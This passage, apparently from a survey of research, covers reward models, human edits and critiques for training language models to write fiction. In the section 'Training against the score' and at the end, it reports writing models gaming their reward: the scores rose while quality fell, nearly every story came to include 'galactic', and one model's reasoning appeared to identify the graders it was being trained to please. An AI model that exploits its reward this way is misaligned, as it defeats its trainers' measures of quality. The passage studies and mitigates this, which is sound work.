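By contrast, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, describes a reward model trained only on human stories. The stories and votes came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. The training set has 43,827 pairs of stories, all from before 2023 and therefore almost certainly written by humans. The test set has 2,480 newer pairs.

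Votes are a crude measure of quality, so the researchers filtered the data. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. They kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one, because an older story has had more time to collect votes. They then removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Without this last step, a small test model reached only 70% accuracy and usually picked the longer story.

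Their best reward model agreed with the voters 78% of the time. The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

Fein and colleagues also ran this model on WQRM's benchmark. It scored close to chance on Synthetic Mirror (50.2%), Art or Artifice (47.2%), LAMP (47.8%) and LM Arena (53.8%). On Style Mimic it scored 66.8%, almost the same as WQRM.

When people wrote both texts, reward models trained on Reddit votes and on professional edits judged equally well. WQRM, which was trained on the edits, did better only when a machine wrote at least one of the texts. On Synthetic Mirror, the model trained on Reddit votes, which could judge stories to some extent but had not been trained on machine prose, did not prefer *New Yorker* fiction to imitations by GPT-4o and Claude. Perhaps Reddit voters would not have preferred it either.

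The two papers report opposite effects from written reasons. Critiques raised the scores of the Llama versions of WQRM by about 10 points. When Fein and colleagues used GPT-4.1's reasons to train a model to write out reasons before choosing a story, its accuracy fell from roughly 78% to 72%. Critiques may supply missing information when there are only 1,000 pairs but interfere when there are 43,827. Or they may have mostly helped Llama spot machine prose, of which LitBench has little or none.

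A reward model that scored well on old pairs also did poorly on new text. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write large batches of stories for 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best 56.4% of the time. The difference in quality should have been easy to see, since the stories came from the extremes of the ranking.

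### What a difference in score means

WQRM did better in a comparable test with professional readers. Nine writers made 300 rankings in all, each of a first draft by GPT-4o or Llama and two versions that a fine-tuned model had edited. All the texts were machine-written, so telling human writing from machine writing was no help.

The writers agreed with WQRM 66% of the time about which of two texts was better. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3. The majority view of three writers matched WQRM's scores more often than an individual writer's view did.

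This is the best evidence that WQRM measures something readers care about, although the edited versions came from models that had learned to imitate the same LAMP edits. A larger gap in scores means a more reliable preference, but the scores need to be scaled down before they go into the Bradley–Terry formula, which would otherwise turn a difference of 3 into a probability of 95%. To match the writers' 80%, each WQRM point would have to count for less than half a point of reward.

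In another test, the researchers reversed all the edits to the paragraphs in LAMP's test set, then restored them one at a time. Each restored edit raised the median score by about 0.2. The researchers had trained WQRM only on untouched drafts and finished paragraphs, not on partly edited ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of fine sensitivity, but a single edit changes the score by too little for readers to reliably confirm the difference. It takes about three edits to change the score by more than 0.5 points, and the writers' choices were nearly random when scores differed by less than that. A trainer can use WQRM to compare a heavily edited paragraph with its draft, but should not use it to decide whether changing one simile was an improvement.

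The steady rise does not show whether WQRM learned to recognize better writing or human writing. Each restored edit replaces some machine words with human ones, so a score for human authorship would rise in much the same way. It would help to repeat the test with human edits that nobody intended as improvements, such as the quota of synonyms in *Triospect*. If those edits also raised the score, WQRM would be responding to human authorship.

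### Other texts and newer judges

Shaib and colleagues ran WQRM on the texts that their copy-editors had checked for slop. They split the news articles into paragraphs because WQRM was trained on paragraphs. The texts were new to the model, but the test isn't fully independent because Chakrabarty worked on both papers. Most texts scored between 5.5 and 7.5.

The scores correlated with the copy-editors' verdicts at 0.25 on news and 0.15 on short answers to search queries. Their correlations with the number of spans the copy-editors marked were 0.48 and 0.19. (The paper reports these as positive numbers but interprets them as quality falling when the number of marks rises.) Even on news, the number of marks accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in scores. The weak correlation with the verdicts is unsurprising, since the copy-editors hardly agreed with each other's verdicts.

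A single score doesn't show where the faults are. Shaib and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find them, using their own marked spans and LAMP's non-fiction edits. The copy-editors had marked only 33% of the text that the model marked, and the model found 22% of what they had marked. Prompting GPT-5 with the full guide to slop worked worse.

All the chatbots in the WQRM comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model might score much higher. However, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) still found a preference for machine prose. People and a language model rated human and machine stories on 11 aspects of creativity, without being told which was which. The model's ratings strongly favoured the machine's stories and differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects.

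Newer tests also remove some of the easy clues. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, has 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese that match in length, factual accuracy and correctness. Ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%, and language models used as judges without further training averaged 53.9%. Generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, reached 81.8%. This result favours written reasons, while LitBench's does not, so how a model learns to produce them must matter. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also favours written reasons, arguing that a score alone doesn't explain why one story is better and so gives a writer model less to learn from.

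### Training against the score

A reward model's mistakes have limited effect when it only chooses among finished texts. *StoryAlign* (2026), for example, used reward models trained on story preferences to each pick the best of 16 stories by a small Llama model, and the picks did well in an automatic evaluation. Mistakes matter much more in reinforcement learning, because the writing model drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text it overrates.

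Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a writing model against WQRM in this way. The nearest evidence concerns LitBench's reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used it to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, with 512 stories per step. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

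By the end of training, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The share of its private reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the reward model's training data, rose from 1% to 59%, so the model had apparently identified whose preferences it was being trained to satisfy.

Baldo and colleagues reduced the damage by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A third model then checked every new story for the habits on the list:

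reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the story

With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. A language model scores the benchmark, so a professional writer might not see the same improvement, but any reader would consider a galaxy in every story a fault.

An alternative is to retrain the reward model on examples of the habits that the writing model exploited. Baldo and colleagues tried this with a different reward model, trained on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of these habits to an original set of about 30,000. Accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. The writing model then exploited the new reward model too, mostly through habits that the added pairs did not target.

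This suggests that paying writers to edit whatever WQRM wrongly rewards may not fix it. WQRM was also trained on only 1,000 pairs, far fewer than either of those reward models, so it probably has more weaknesses to exploit.

A model trained against WQRM might learn to cut too much, because WQRM's edited paragraphs are usually shorter than the drafts. Its prose could end up free of clichés only because it has so little content. The familiar pattern is the opposite. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes how training against a single score makes answers longer and adds passages praising the model's own work. Its model trained this way wrote answers with a mean length of 1,872, of which 417 was needless explanation. The same base model, trained with a reward model that writes critiques and compares answers, averaged 1,292, of which 58 was needless explanation.

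Some researchers have given up on trained reward models for fiction. *POLARIS* (2026) argues that these models reduce quality to one number and become less reliable as the writing model's output moves away from the texts they were trained on. It instead uses a leading language model as the judge at each training step, with a detailed rubric that requires separate scores and evidence from the story. However, the judge may itself prefer machine prose.

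## Models that edit their own drafts

Writers' edits can also teach a model to revise its own paragraphs. Chakrabarty and colleagues argued that simply asking a model to improve a passage works badly, because the model can't identify which words are weak or determine how much to change. They divided revision into small steps and gave the model examples of writers' edits. In two blind tests, professional writers preferred the model's revisions to the unedited drafts. One of the tests also included versions edited by writers, and the judges preferred those to the model's.

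### Find, rewrite, replace

The model first reads a paragraph, lists the spans that need work and assigns each one to a LAMP category. It then rewrites the spans one at a time, using a separate prompt for each category that contains a definition and 25 examples of writers' replacements. The new wordings replace the old ones, and the rest of the paragraph stays the same.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether the three models that had written LAMP's drafts could find the spans that needed editing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest span precision, 0.46, compared with 0.57 between one writer and another. Five examples in the prompt were enough to reach 0.46. Raising the number to 25 lowered Llama 3.1's precision from 0.45 to 0.38. When the category also had to match, the best model scored 0.21, close to the writers' 0.23.

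Precision doesn't count missed faults, so a model that marked only one obvious cliché could score 1. The researchers chose precision because models tend to mark too much, and counting the faults they caught would not penalise that.

In one draft, an anxious woman named Becky can't eat, so she paces her apartment, waters her plants and settles down with a book. The draft begins with "her thoughts a tangled mess of worries and what-ifs", which the model reduced to "Becky's thoughts spiral". It also shortened the description of a neighbour walking a dog from "oblivious to her inner turmoil" to "oblivious". At the end, Becky finds "a moment of peace in the chaos of her mind", which the model changed to "a small respite". The edits cut the paragraph from 186 words to 132.

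A writer who edited the same draft cut it only to 166 words. The writer kept "The knot in her stomach loosens", which the model had replaced with "She exhales slowly", another stock sign of relief. The writer also added "It was the right impulse" after Becky goes to the bookshelf. In both versions the plants droop on the windowsill and the scene ends in consolation. Everything about Becky in both versions would fit most anxious people, and it is hard to say that the writer did better.

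### The 2024 test

Twelve of LAMP's 18 writers returned to judge the results. For each of 200 drafts, three of them ranked the original, a writer's edit and an edit by the model that had written the draft, for 600 rankings in all. The versions appeared in random order without labels, and the writers were told to ignore length.

To produce the machine edits, Chakrabarty and colleagues had the model find and rewrite spans in half of the drafts. In the other half, it only rewrote spans that a LAMP writer had marked. The table gives the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

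| Who found the spans | Draft | Machine edit | Writer's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2.55 | 1.99 | 1.47 |
| A writer | 2.47 | 1.99 | 1.53 |

The writers ranked the human edit first 65% of the time and the unedited draft last 60% of the time. The machine edits were better than the drafts by a statistically significant margin, but clearly worse than the writers' edits.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares the total of the ranks that each text receives:

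W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of judges, n is the number of texts, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each text's total and the average total. If three judges put three texts in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9. The average total is 6, so S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and W is 1. If one judge swaps the top two texts, the totals become 4, 5 and 9, S falls to 14 and W to 0.78.

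The writers' W was 0.505, which Chakrabarty and colleagues call moderate. But random rankings by three judges average 0.33, so if 0.505 is an average over the 200 sets, it is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Judging by the average ranks, three writers who had each ranked a different set would also have scored about 0.50, because most writers put the human edit first and the draft last. The judges apparently preferred edited text in general but agreed very little about which paragraphs were exceptions.

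None of the judges ranked a paragraph they had already seen or edited. But they had all edited for LAMP, so they had practised removing the same seven kinds of fault, and the model's prompts contained rewrites by writers from the same group. The judges were probably quicker than most readers to notice that a cliché had been removed, and the test doesn't measure how much other readers would have cared about such changes.

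### Finding faults or mending them

Giving the model the spans a writer had marked did not improve its average rank. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is rewriting faulty spans, not finding them.

One of their examples supports this. A draft describes dust on a window sill as "a quiet testament to the daily upheaval outside". The model was given the phrase already marked as a fault by a writer, and changed it to "a reminder of the ongoing transformation outside", which still explains the dust to the reader.

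The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is not fully direct because the two halves of the test used different paragraphs. A model that chooses its own spans may also choose ones it can fix, which would make up for missing some of the faults a writer would have marked.

*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* gives some evidence on the other side. In this 2026 study, language models wrote stories based on Persian proverbs, then revised them after receiving a critique. Stories by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model improved more when a larger Gemma model critiqued them than when the smaller model critiqued its own work. A language model scored those stories. People also judged 40 stories that the larger model had revised by itself, each paired with its original, and preferred the revision in 65% of pairs. With so few pairs, a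 result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in 25 if people had no preference.

The two results may both be right. An overwritten phrase is easy to spot, so a better diagnosis adds little. It is harder to tell that a story has missed the point of its proverb, and a model can't fix that problem without first detecting it.

### What models repair well and badly

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared individual machine edits with the writers' edits. The table shows some of their examples.

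| Fault | Draft | Machine edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple prose | "confusion clouded his understanding", compared to haze over a park | "he remained confused" | Says the same thing plainly |
| Exposition at the end of a sentence | "a silent reminder of everything it once meant" | (deleted) | Matches what writers do |
| Run-on sentence | "realizing it was her high school sweetheart, Alex" | "It was Alex, her high school sweetheart." | Close to the writer's edit |
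| Cliché | "the vibrant tapestry that is Los Angeles" | "the city's diversity" | Removes the image but stays vague |
| Poor sentence structure | "as if acknowledging a pact of respect" | "honoring a mutual respect" | Paraphrases the fault |
| Lack of detail | "the city's frustrations and disappointments" | Adds "his eyes a deep well of anger and desperation" | Creates new purple prose |

The machine edits stood out only in the purple prose category. Repairing purple prose usually means rewording the same thing more simply, which models already did well. It requires no information about the character or the place.

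Models could also remove stated subtext, where the narrator explains what the reader should infer, when it followed a comma at the end of a sentence. They did worse when the explanation was spread over a longer passage. In one draft, a long sentence describes a character named Bella thinking about how far her plans are from her parents' hopes. The model split it in two, which made it easier to read but gave the moral its own sentence, "Growth, she understood, often demands difficult choices."

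Missing detail was the hardest fault to repair. The phrase about "a pact of respect" describes how a man tips. The writer who edited it supplied a fact, "always leaving a 22% tip", which gives a reader a better idea of the man than either version of the phrase. In another draft, a woman's irritation at a noise turns into calm. The writer explained why by adding that the noise meant "she wasn't the only one awake at this hour", while the model described the noise as "almost hypnotic" and put her into a trance.

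Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that models lack the sensory experience that good details come from, and that training on preferences pushes them towards safe, generic descriptions. They didn't test either explanation. The examples in the prompt may also contribute. A model can't learn from them which fact to invent, so it may just copy the extra description that the successful edits have in common.

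Models also deleted more than writers did. About 25% of the edits in 200 machine-edited paragraphs were deletions, compared with 18% in LAMP. Deletion is fairly safe because it can't add a new cliché, but a model that relies on it will produce short, clean paragraphs with little content.

### Twenty edits and a judge

In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced the long prompts with fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on records of how writers had edited LAMP's drafts. Each record contains, in order, a draft, its faulty spans and their categories, a replacement for each span, and the edited paragraph. The trained models follow the same steps, finding and rewriting faulty spans before producing the finished text.

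A model can edit the same draft differently each time it runs. The researchers used best-of-N selection to choose among these edits. They generated 20 edited versions of each draft, scored them with WQRM, the reward model trained on LAMP, and kept the highest-scoring one.

The method depends on variation among the candidates, because selecting from nearly identical ones achieves almost nothing. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 100 about 2.5, so each further gain requires many more candidates. Selection also improves the prose only as far as the scores reflect quality, because the highest-scoring candidate may be the one that WQRM overrates most.

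The test used 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing, half by each model. The researchers discarded every candidate edit that WQRM scored below its draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, one of the remaining edits chosen at random, and the edit with the highest score. Three writers judged each set.

| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring edit | 1.58 |
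| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

The random edit was only 0.17 of a rank better than the draft, and the highest-scoring edit was another 0.51 better, so three-quarters of the improvement came from selection. The true share may be higher, because WQRM had already removed the candidates it scored below the draft. An edit picked at random from all the candidates might have been no better than the draft.

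*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette, 2025) is consistent with this. The study had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o suggest improvements to texts and carry them out. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, the models often treated good and poor changes as equally acceptable. Such a model can produce a good edit but needs something else to pick it out.

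The 2025 test doesn't show whether the editing was necessary, because the researchers didn't include a comparison in which WQRM chose among 20 new drafts instead. Selection can work without editing. In *StoryAlign*, people ranked 16 unedited stories per prompt, and they ranked the one its reward model chose below another reward model's choice less than 30% of the time. The 2025 test also had no versions edited by writers, so it can't show whether fine-tuning and selection had narrowed the gap that the 2024 test found.

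In one set of three texts, WQRM scored the draft 3.30, the random edit 4.43 and the highest-scoring edit 6.84. In the draft, the narrator gives a first novel to their father, who predicts literary greatness and later dies. The random edit outscored the draft even though it explains twice, in sentences close together, that the father had not said such things before. The highest-scoring edit cuts a closing image of the father's belief as "a compass" and ends with "I swear I can still hear him now."

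The writers ranked these three versions in the same order as WQRM did. The versions are also in order of length, at about 275, 245 and 175 words. One example can't show whether WQRM usually picks a short candidate, but a comparison with the shortest of the 20 edits would have been easy to add.

The highest-scoring edit had the best average rank in all three genres and for both models. Its advantage was larger for fiction than for non-fiction, and larger for GPT-4o than for Llama. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute these differences to WQRM's training data, which was mostly fiction and, they write, included nothing by Llama. The claim about Llama is puzzling, since Llama wrote many of LAMP's drafts. They also concede that the edited text is nowhere near expert quality.

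### Newer models as editors

Both tests used models from 2024, and more recent studies have mostly addressed different questions. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) applied the prompted version of the procedure to 278 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini as the editor, to test whether software could still recognise them as machine-written from their plots and narration. It could, almost as well as before. The study didn't test whether readers thought the editing had made the stories better.

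Some researchers train models to criticise or revise without using writers' edits. In *R2-Write* (2026), a model is given an article and an evaluation of its faults, then asked to write an inner monologue in which the author seems to discover those faults unaided. The monologue and the revision that follows become training data. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth trained a model to comment on stories, with higher rewards for comments that were specific to the story, helped to improve it and dealt with its most serious fault. Its feedback did better than that of leading models, including Gemini, in both human evaluations and automatic tests.

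The LAMP procedure treats every marked span alike, so a model can correct eight phrases in the Becky paragraph without flagging the scene as generic. The reward for finding the most serious fault addresses this weakness.

Current models can also change prose in ways that LAMP's writers would probably have reversed. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking. All three models shifted each of the 13 style features he measured in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%, and the share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. One narrator's "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9".

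The revised stories also had more abstract nouns, more phrases such as "looking back" and "I now realize", and fewer words such as "because". The models were adding to human prose the kind of explicit statements of meaning that LAMP's writers spent much of their time removing from machine prose. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes only about a third smaller on average.

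These results don't show that the stories got worse, because van Nuenen measured style, not quality. The models were also free to rewrite everything. The find-and-rewrite procedure should limit this kind of drift because it changes only marked words, but none of these studies compared the two approaches on the same texts.

Studies of other genres suggest that models still edit sentences better than whole texts, and that guidance helps. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reliably improved the sentences of scientific abstracts but struggled with how the ideas fitted together. Giving them explicit criteria improved the structure. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models' revisions of essays about self-driving cars contained more emotional language than the originals, and the increase was larger when the models had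 no expert comments on the draft.

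## Whether edits and critiques teach more than pairwise labels

Professional writers preferred the models' revisions to the unedited drafts, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not have LAMP's writers spend the same time choosing between drafts, so their work doesn't show whether the edits were worth the extra effort. A writer could probably have compared two or three pairs of paragraphs in the seven minutes it took to edit one paragraph.

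In a fair test, the same annotators would work on the same prompts for the same number of hours, and only what they do with the drafts would change. Matching the number of training pairs would not be enough, because an edit usually takes longer than a choice. Researchers would train copies of one model on each kind of feedback, using the loss that best suits it, and have readers compare the copies' writing blind. They would also need a copy trained on revisions that a model made without human help, to check whether revision itself, rather than the human edits, explains any improvement.

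Comparing WQRM with the reward model that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit votes is a poor test of whether edits and critiques teach more than pairwise labels, because the two models learned from different people's judgements of different texts, in very different amounts.

### Marked spans against plain choices

The study that comes closest to testing this question with human annotators is by CH-Wang and colleagues at Columbia University, Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University. They collected Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and papers about AI, and had GPT-4.1 write deliberately difficult questions based on them. One question asked for a staff training programme, inspired by a restaurant review, that would balance sass with professionalism. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model they wanted to improve then wrote two answers to each question.

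Four annotators marked the spans they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked their reasons and then chose the better answer. A pilot with three other people had produced 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

Llama then repaired the disliked spans in turn, using the annotator's reasons. This gave the researchers several training sets to compare:

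- ordinary preference pairs, made of the two original answers and the annotator's choice
- first edits, which pair the original answer with the version after one repair
- full rewrites, which pair the original with the version after every repair
- stepwise edits, which pair each version with the one before it

Four people made 263 comparisons of the trained models' answers to 40 new questions. A judge based on GPT-4 made another 2,898 comparisons, using 138 questions. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, where a lead of R points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400)). The table gives the ratings, with 95% confidence intervals for each model's gap from the top-rated model.

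| Training data | Elo, human judges | Gap from the top model | Elo, GPT-4 judge | Gap from the top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 | −314 to −223 |
| Full rewrites, by imitation only | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 | −313 to −234 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 | −291 to −207 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 | −232 to −147 |
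| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 | −57 to +31 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 | −76 to +28 |
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | (top model) | 1629 | (top model) |

The stepwise model scored 169 points higher than the one trained on ordinary preference pairs, so people should prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (51% to 81%), and only just excludes a tie. The gap was larger and much more certain when GPT-4 was the judge.

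The 60-point advantage of first edits over ordinary pairs is less certain. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that even a single edit is better than a plain choice, but they give no interval for that gap, and their human judges compared each pairing of the seven models only about a dozen times. The GPT-4 judge did also rank first edits above ordinary pairs.

Marking spans added only 9% to the annotators' time. The full task took 455 seconds and produced one preference label and enough marks for 9.4 stepwise pairs, or about 44 seconds per training pair. The researchers warn that different kinds of pairs may not be equally useful, and their results support this, since the model trained on 1,303 stepwise pairs did hardly better than the one trained on 277.

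Every method except the full stepwise one used 277 pairs, so the researchers matched the amount of data, not the hours spent annotating. Matching hours might have widened the gap, since one session yields only one preference label but rewrites of two answers.

The annotators agreed moderately on their choices but hardly at all on exactly which spans to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues don't think this means the data is bad, because the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault. Training on repairs to faults that other annotators hadn't marked still improved their model.

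### What might explain the gap

The comparison was not quite even, because all the models that learned from repairs had first imitated the full rewrites, and the one that learned from ordinary preferences had not. Imitation alone did not improve Llama, but it may still have prepared the model for the later training. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports results with and without an imitation step for a translation model trained on translators' corrections. For English to Russian, preference training alone scored 89.7 on an automatic measure of quality, and imitation followed by the same preference training scored 95.6. Before training, however, that model could barely follow the instruction to translate into Russian. For German, which it could already translate into well, both methods scored 95.9. Llama could already answer questions, so the German result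 is probably the better guide, and the imitation step may have mattered little.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that CH-Wang and colleagues never had Llama revise its answers without the annotators' marks, though they mention the idea as future work. The marks may have helped by showing Llama what to fix, or any second attempt might have given a useful contrast when paired with the first. It is therefore hard to say how much the annotators contributed.

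Findings from these answers may also not apply to fiction. Annotators could complain that an answer was off topic or credited the wrong source, which a small model can often fix. It is less clear that Llama could fix a paragraph of prose. In one of its answers, about a disappointed review of a restaurant called Nacho Daddy, the draft said that the reviewer wanted more toppings. The rewrite explained at length why toppings matter, ending with "a broader expectation for attention to detail in nacho preparation". This may have pleased an annotator who wanted more depth, but LAMP's writers would probably have cut it.

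The researchers tested one small model and don't know whether the method would help a leading one.

### One model as judge and reviser

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had already run a more closely matched comparison in 2024, with a language model as the annotator. They used the same 32,000 prompts and the same Llama 3 8B model throughout. GPT-4 Turbo either chose between two of Llama's answers or lightly revised one, and they trained Llama on the resulting pairs.

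The table gives the gain over the original model, in percentage points. The hard questions have known answers and come in two sets, released in June and August 2024. The last column is AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers and corrects for their length.

| Pairs | Loss | Hard questions, June | Hard questions, August | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | DPO | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.98 |
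| Chosen | APO-zero | 4.65 | 5.35 | 5.51 |
| Revised | DPO | 0.55 | 5.05 | 2.65 |
| Revised | APO-zero | 7.65 | 5.95 | 5.08 |

Under DPO, chosen pairs beat revisions on all three measures. Under APO-zero, revisions did better on the hard questions, while chosen pairs stayed slightly ahead on AlpacaEval. Chosen pairs did better still on AlpacaEval under APO-down, gaining 7.63 points. A researcher who tested only DPO, the most popular loss, would have concluded that revisions weren't worth the effort.

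D'Oosterlinck and colleagues rely mainly on the hard questions, because AlpacaEval has no known answers and because they could run the hard questions on every saved version of the model. For prose, AlpacaEval should probably count for more. A reviser can correct a factual error, as GPT-4 Turbo did when Llama counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three, whereas a judge can only choose between the answers it is given. But few faults in a short story are factual. AlpacaEval measures which answer a reader prefers, which is closer to what a trainer of fiction models wants to know, even though the reader in this case is another model.

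Another comparison favours light revision over heavy rewriting. The researchers paired Llama's answers with answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written from scratch, and training on those pairs with DPO lowered the June score by 5.00 points. Preferred text from a better writer was evidently not enough, and text that kept most of the draft was safer to train on. The same reasoning favours line edits over published paragraphs as training data.

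### The same workers, three tasks

A 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues came close to the right design for comparing types of feedback. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, the same worker chose between two machine summaries, commented on a third and then wrote an ideal summary, so the posts and workers were the same for all three types.

The researchers used the comments to make revised summaries, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They used the choices to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 summaries. Any difference in the results could therefore come from the training method rather than the feedback. The researchers also don't appear to have equalised the time workers spent on each kind of feedback.

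"Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale" reports that written comments and pairwise choices worked better together than either did alone. A model that had learned from comments wrote 64 summaries of each text, and a reward model trained on the choices picked the best one. Evaluators preferred that summary to a good human-written one 50.8% of the time. The comments and choices therefore seem to have taught different things, although picking from 64 candidates would improve most models.

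*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compares marking errors with correcting them in machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Ten annotators, most of them translation students, each marked the errors in 100 sentences, corrected 100 others and chose between the two methods for 100 more. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The annotators agreed more on how much of a sentence was wrong when they corrected it (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they marked it (0.20). These scores don't measure agreement on which words were wrong. Training on either marks or corrections improved the models.

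When annotators could choose between marking the errors in a sentence and correcting them, they marked 62% of the sentences, yet 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. The fee was the same either way, so correcting, which took longer, meant lower hourly pay. People who know how a sentence should read may find it frustrating only to mark the mistake.

### Experiments without a pairwise rival

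Several more recent studies compare ways of learning from edits but don't include ordinary preference labels. Misra and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to simulate a user who edited emails and summaries to suit a hidden list of preferences, such as a brief style or the second person. They simulated both a thorough user, who edited for the whole list, and a partial user, who edited for only a few items at a time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries, then wrote 200 new texts for the thorough user to edit.

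The figures are the average number of changes per word of draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough user | Summaries, partial user | Emails, thorough user | Emails, partial user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
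| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating the partial user's summaries barely helped, as the researchers' theory predicts. DPO did well on emails, but when the user was thorough, it made summaries worse than no training did. The DPO models also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries but barely helped with emails from the partial user. The last method, which learns during use which trained model's output needs the least editing, came close to the best result in every case without achieving it.

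A trainer who already has edits can learn a good deal from this experiment about how to use them. It doesn't show whether to collect edits rather than pairwise labels, because it didn't also have the simulated user choose between two drafts, which would have been easy to add. A hidden preference for brevity is also not much like a writer's dislike of a simile.

Real edits can add facts that the model had no way to know, a problem these simulated edits lacked. *Actionable Feedback* examined 30,000 medical notes that a commercial product had drafted and clinicians had edited. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained something the product could not have known, perhaps a test result or a remark the patient made. A model trained to reproduce such notes learns to add details it has no evidence for.

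Because real notes are confidential, the experiments used draft hospital summaries for 5,821 admissions. GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what a clinician had written. After learning to imitate the edited summaries, three small models covered more of what clinicians thought important, but all three became less accurate. The Qwen model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then had a program find the unsupported additions and undo them before training. The models kept much of their improvement and mostly stayed as accurate as before. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In eight, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on the filtered edits instead, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

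Inventing facts is much less of a problem in fiction, where a new detail about Mila's job cannot be false. But nearly a quarter of LAMP's instructions came from travel writing, food writing, advice and personal essays. One edit improves the Miyako's paragraph by adding the death of the narrator's mother. A model that learned to do this could add a death that never happened to a user's essay about a meal.

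The researchers also tried to remove edits that reflected one clinician's preferences rather than a general improvement, which was harder. Their program agreed with the nurse practitioners on only 13 of 25 edits, and the nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16. Some of the edits it removed as personal would probably have been useful for training. With fiction, such a filter might have to remove nearly every edit.

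### Critiques against scores

Ye and Benton (2026) tested critiques on stories in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. Claude wrote a detailed critique of a story and scored it out of 100.

The researchers used Opus to stand in for an expert who doesn't have time to grade every story. They trained a second copy of Qwen to imitate Opus's critiques and scores, and this copy graded the writer model during training. The writer gradually learned to exploit the grader's mistakes, so the researchers periodically had Opus critique a new batch of stories and retrained the grader on them.

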